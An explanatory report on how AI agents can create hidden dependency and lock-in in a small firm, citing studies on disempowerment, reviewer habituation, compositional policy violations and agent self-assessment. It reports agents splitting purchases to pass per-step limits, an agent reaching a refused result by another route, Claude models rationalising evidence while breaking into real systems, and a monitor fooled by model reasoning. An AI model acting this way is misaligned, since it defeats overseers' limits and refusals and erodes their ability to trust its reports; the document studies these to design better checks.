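The 22.9% figure doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. Ten reviewers from the project judged that the user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The pressure may not explain much of the failure rate, though. In a smaller experiment, models failed 39.8% of the time when the simulated user had adversarial instructions and 35.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

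An AI judge scored the conversations, and outside experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But its verdicts can still depend on a debatable view of what helps people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat completing a student's task without teaching anything as harmful. By Anthropic's standard, the same help could be acceptable for an office worker who wants the task done and doesn't want to learn it. The result is therefore good evidence that models often do learners' work for them, but much weaker evidence about a firm that deliberately hands over a task.

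### Disempowerment in real conversations

Simulated users may behave differently from real ones. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from real users of Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, which they define as a person's beliefs about reality becoming inaccurate, their value judgements no longer reflecting their own values, or their actions conflicting with those values.

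One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale. On a sample that people also rated, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

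The study also bears on Anthropic's standard of reflection. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. Yet some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Immediate approval is therefore a poor substitute for what users would endorse on reflection, and training a model on such ratings may encourage the wrong kind of reliance.

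Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about dependency. First, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, for privacy reasons. Signs of severe reliance included asking the assistant whether to shower or eat first, and distress about message limits. A firm's dependence on an invoice agent would probably leave no such signs. Each night's record would show another batch of correctly matched invoices, and the 250th would look much like the first. Second, the initial screening removed purely technical work, so it might have discarded these records even if they had been in the sample.

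The second is Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, which counts loss of skill only when the person needs the skill to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. If a clerk forgets how to match a part-delivery but still understands the situation and agrees with the firm's decision, the clerk doesn't count as disempowered. The definition is reasonable for a study of personal autonomy, but it makes a low rate of disempowerment weak evidence that people could still do their work without AI.

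### Testing what an agent leaves behind

An invoice agent could do well on all these tests of conversation and still lock the firm in. It might ask sensible questions, leave the decision to the manager, decline to become anyone's friend and give the trainee hints instead of answers, but store its rules in a format that only its provider can read and archive the procedure where the clerks can't find it. An agent that was curt with everyone but wrote each rule to a shared text file would be much easier to replace.

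Some agent benchmarks examine changes outside the conversation. AppWorld, released in 2024, gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and the like. Its tests inspect the apps' databases afterwards and fail an agent that has made changes the task didn't call for. τ-bench, also from 2024, has agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and compares the final database with the correct one.

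These benchmarks can detect when an agent deletes the wrong file or refunds the wrong customer. They are less suited to detecting lock-in, because they compare an agent's changes with what the task required. If the firm has asked the agent to take over matching and feed five other processes, those five connections count as correct changes. The tests also stop when the task is complete, which is when dependency begins to grow.

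A test for lock-in would have to continue after the agent is gone. KC and Budathoki's experiment with interrupted coding agents comes fairly close, but it had no baseline in which the first agent was never involved. The following design adds that baseline, but it is a proposal and has no results yet.

1. Make two copies of a small simulated firm, with its files, programs and written procedures.
2. Let the agent run one process in the first copy for several simulated months. In the second copy, continue the process in the old way.
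3. Remove the agent from the first copy, along with its accounts and everything stored with its provider.
4. Give the same successor, a person or a different AI model, the job of running the process in each copy, using only what remains there.
5. Compare how long the successor takes to start and how many cases it handles correctly.

Both copies should receive the same new cases, including some that require a rule the agent learned while working. This kind of benchmark would give an agent credit for writing its rules in plain language, even if an agent that kept its rules in its provider's format matched invoices equally well while both were running.

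A simulated firm could reveal lost files, missing rules and closed accounts. It couldn't measure how much the clerks had forgotten, because the designers would have to decide in advance how quickly simulated clerks forget. Measuring forgetting would still require testing real clerks.

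## All the checks applied to one proposed action

No benchmark yet removes the agent and tests what is left, so a firm has to judge each proposal with the checks it already has. The table compares the eight indicators. A false alarm is a warning sign from an action that does little harm, and a miss is a real dependency that the check fails to detect.

| Indicator | Signal | Where to read it | Observability class | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
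|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Hours and money needed to rebuild elsewhere | Configuration, price list, a manager's estimate | Readable now, partly answerable by a person | Testing that a withdrawn model would require anyway | Rules the agent learns after approval |
| Exit options | Notice period, fees, export rights | The contract | Answerable by a person, or readable now if someone has filed it | A cancellation fee on a contract that ends next month | An export right that leaves out the agent's memory |
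| File formats | Who can read the file, and whether a second program gets the same results | The specification, then a round-trip test | Readable now, but the results need a trial | An unpublished format that rival programs open well, like .doc | A status code that only the old program explains |
| Fallback procedures | Commands that delete, disable or revoke the old method | Planned commands, usage logs | Readable now, but whether the fallback works is visible only later | Deleting a procedure that a better one has replaced | A hospital protocol stored on the intranet that fails |
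| Concentration of knowledge | How many people can explain the rules | Change history, then questions to a named person | Computable from a model, then answerable by a person | A sole author who left good documentation, as at Homebrew Cask | A clerk's name beside rules the clerk never read |
| Number of dependents | New direct and indirect dependents | Configuration, system map, access log | Mostly computable from a model | Processes that any supplier of the same file could feed | The buyer's private spreadsheet |
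| Single points of failure | Components whose removal stops the work | A dependency diagram | Computable from a model | The office server, which is in the baseline too | A cloud company that two providers share |
| Loss of skill | Practice the proposal removes, then unaided scores | The proposal, then drills | Practice is readable now, skill visible only later | A lower score on a harder set of cases | New staff who never learned the work |

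Most of the misses happened because nobody had recorded the fact, as with the buyer's spreadsheet, or because it didn't exist yet, as with the rules the agent will learn.

A reviewer can count dependents and find single points of failure by comparing two descriptions of the firm, one with the agent and one without. Only a drill or a trial can show whether the clerks can restart the work or whether a second program can use an export. A person has to say which cloud a supplier rents and whether the firm wants to keep the skill.

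In most of the cases, backups worked less well in use than on paper. Hospital staff had procedures they didn't follow, and test flights exposed gaps in the FAA's beacon coverage. Homebrew Cask is an exception, since it did better than its truck factor suggested. The cases differ most in how long a repair takes. npm restored left-pad the same afternoon because it had a copy, but a clerk's lost skill has no copy to restore. A firm with little time for drills should therefore spend it on whatever would take longest to restore.

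### The revised proposal

The invoice agent can keep its nightly matching and change four things around it.

- It writes each rule it learns to a plain text file that the clerks can read.
- Each month, one clerk matches 45 past invoices by hand, 15 of them with planted errors. The two clerks take turns.
- Once a quarter, the firm switches the agent off for a day without warning, and both clerks match that day's invoices from the written procedure. The procedure stays where they can open it.
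- The manager names one clerk as the person who can explain the rules and the other as deputy. Both study every new rule.

The monthly sample takes 7.5 hours, the new rules take 100 minutes, and the quarterly drill averages 2.5 hours a month. If planting the errors and counting the dependents takes another two hours, the total is just under 14 hours a month. The firm therefore still saves about 136 of the original 150 hours, and the protection costs about $550 a month in staff time.

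| Indicator | Proposal as written | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| Exit option | Unknown until someone reads the contract | Unchanged |
| Invoices handled correctly after a move | 84% | 99% |
| First missed deadline in an outage | Friday of the first week | None, if both clerks are free |
| Rules the clerks know after nine months | 40 of 85 | 85 of 85, if they study each one |
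| Directly connected processes | 5 | 5 |
| Single points of failure | Office server, agent's program, provider | Office server |
| Errors caught when the agent stops after a year | 56% | 93% |

Two rows don't change. A manager still has to read the contract and ask for export rights in writing. The firm could route the agent's results through the clerks' CSV file so someone else could supply the same columns, but five processes would still need those columns.

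The margin in the last row is thinner than it looks. Because the clerks take turns, each goes two months between samples, and under the earlier assumptions their skill would eventually fall to about 7.5 just before a turn, only slightly above the 7.3 the firm needs. If the scores slip, each clerk could match half the sample every month, which would take the same number of hours.

The restart also depends on the clerks' new managers releasing them. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the authority and technical means to stop an AI system and still struggle to stop it, because it has no workable alternative. The unannounced drill tests whether the managers will release the clerks, as well as whether the clerks remember the work.

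### Small changes that add up

Suppose the firm approves the revised proposal in January. The clerks can restart within a day, and the firm can wait up to four days before payments become late. The manager then accepts any later change that adds no more than a day to the restart. (The changes below are invented.)

| Month | Change the agent makes | Added to restart | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|
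| March | Moves the orders to a system the clerks have no account for | 1 day | 2 days |
| May | Saves delivery records in a format that spreadsheets can't open | 1 day | 3 days |
| August | Splits the procedure among several documents | Half a day | 3.5 days |
| October | Stops updating the CSV file | 1 day | 4.5 days |

Every change passes, and by October an outage would make payments late. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) gives a similar example of a purchasing agent that may spend $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, which total $270. The paper argues that single-step checks would miss this however accurate they were, because no single step contains the total.

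The damage can grow quickly when several agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a simulation of fifty purchasing agents for a company that could tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy. Every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by the end reaching an average of 2.4 times the limit. When the agents shared a running balance, the company stayed within its limit in every run.

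Dependencies persist from one day to the next, so the firm can't track them with a total that resets daily, as it would for a spending limit. It needs a running total of what it has lost since a fixed starting point, here January, and that total should fall only when somebody restores something lost. If the manager compared each month only with the one before, the baseline would already include the earlier losses. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this mistake among experts who judged depleted fish stocks against those at the start of their own careers.

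Under US clean-air rules, pollution in an area with clean air may rise only by a set amount above a legally defined baseline, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review*. Such cumulative increases are hard to track well, though. Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026) found in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* that many long-standing problems with cumulative effects analysis persist.

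Three separate totals would probably be enough for the invoice agent: days to restart, number of dependents, and number of rules that no person knows. Adding them together could hide a large loss. The record should also include the cause of each change, because some changes would have happened without the agent.

The change that breaks the limit isn't necessarily the worst one. Kurady and colleagues describe steps that could run in either order, with whichever came last breaking the limit. In October, the manager could therefore refuse the agent's request, or approve it and give the clerks accounts for the system that the orders moved to in March.

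### Reviewers who get used to approving

A running total helps only if the person who sees it is still paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers from January to July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

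The agents' code may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. Reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, since approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habit under a growing workload, partly because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less.

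*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that the comments had not become shorter, less varied or less specific. Reviewers apparently commented less often, but no more carelessly. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their own result shows the opposite trend, with a growing share of agents' merged changes getting at least some human review. Both results can be true if more changes get a review but each review is lighter.

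Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands, and replaced one of those commands with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so people might do better at work, but probably not well enough for a firm to rely on their approval after 50 requests in a day.

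According to the same article, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. Plans may need more correction than commands, but the difference is still a good reason to present the invoice proposal to the manager as one plan.

The information shown in the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, so the request looks harmless. Eighty volunteers judged similar requests, half of which were unsafe.

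| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Command, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last improvement, from the log to the single statement, could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

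Asking less often may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges 25 requests reliably and then tires. When the agent referred every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred about two-thirds. This result follows from the assumption that people tire, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. The firm could also use Anthropic's method and occasionally submit a request that reviewers should reject, much as it plants errors in the clerks' invoices.

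### An agent that judges its own proposal

If a firm with tired reviewers lets the agent run the checks alone, the agent may explain away evidence of a problem. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, the model kept explaining away considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

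Anthropic at first accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation, because they said so, but later withdrew that conclusion. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake by accepting the argument in the model's reasoning. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and an invoice agent isn't carrying out an attack. But it could still misread what is happening in an office in a way that suits its task. It might see that nobody has opened the CSV file for three weeks and conclude that nobody needs it, when the buyer is on holiday.

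In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this bias when models rated their own fixes in everyday programming. The models rated a fix that worked above one that failed 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when they gave the rating in the same reply as the fix. Telling a model that it had written the fix did not produce the bias by itself.

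However, a fresh conversation doesn't remove overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of a set of difficult programming tasks, while separate instances that reviewed the solutions estimated a 77% chance of success on average. When the reviewing models were told to look for bugs, the share of failed solutions that they rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45% across three models.

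Both experiments support having a second instance, preferably of a different model, review the proposal without seeing the agent's conversation and with instructions to find faults. However, neither experiment asked models to judge dependency, where the agent would have even less feedback to learn from.

### Who runs the checks, and when to log, ask or stop

The agent can readily list the files, connections and permissions it would change. A separate program should keep the running totals from the systems' own logs, since the agent's account may leave things out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor of this kind that caught 89.2% of 120 violations, so people still need to check for violations it misses. The clerks can correct factual mistakes about the work. The manager decides, but someone else should run the drills because the manager gains the 150 hours.

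Most changes don't need a question. The firm can sort them with a short set of rules.

| Response | When | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Staff could undo the change without the agent, and every total stays within its limit | Adding a rule to the text file |
| Ask | Only a person knows the answer, or the change would be hard to undo | Connecting a sixth process |
| Stop | A total would pass its limit, the last fallback would disappear, or essential evidence is missing | Ending updates to the CSV file in October |

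An agent needs a rule for missing evidence because it can easily treat the gap as a sign that an action is safe. Hossain and colleagues' monitor gives actions with an incomplete history a separate verdict, "unknown", and blocks them in its strictest setting. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, lists repeated contradictory observations as one reason to stop. If the access log shows no readers but a clerk says the buyer uses the file every Monday, the agent should stop until someone has asked the buyer.

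When someone refuses an action, the agent shouldn't reach the same result another way. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused an agent several permissions, and it carried on by another route. If the manager won't let the invoice agent archive the procedure, the agent shouldn't move it to a folder the clerks can't open. If nobody answers a question, the agent holds off on the change and matches that night's invoices as it did the night before.
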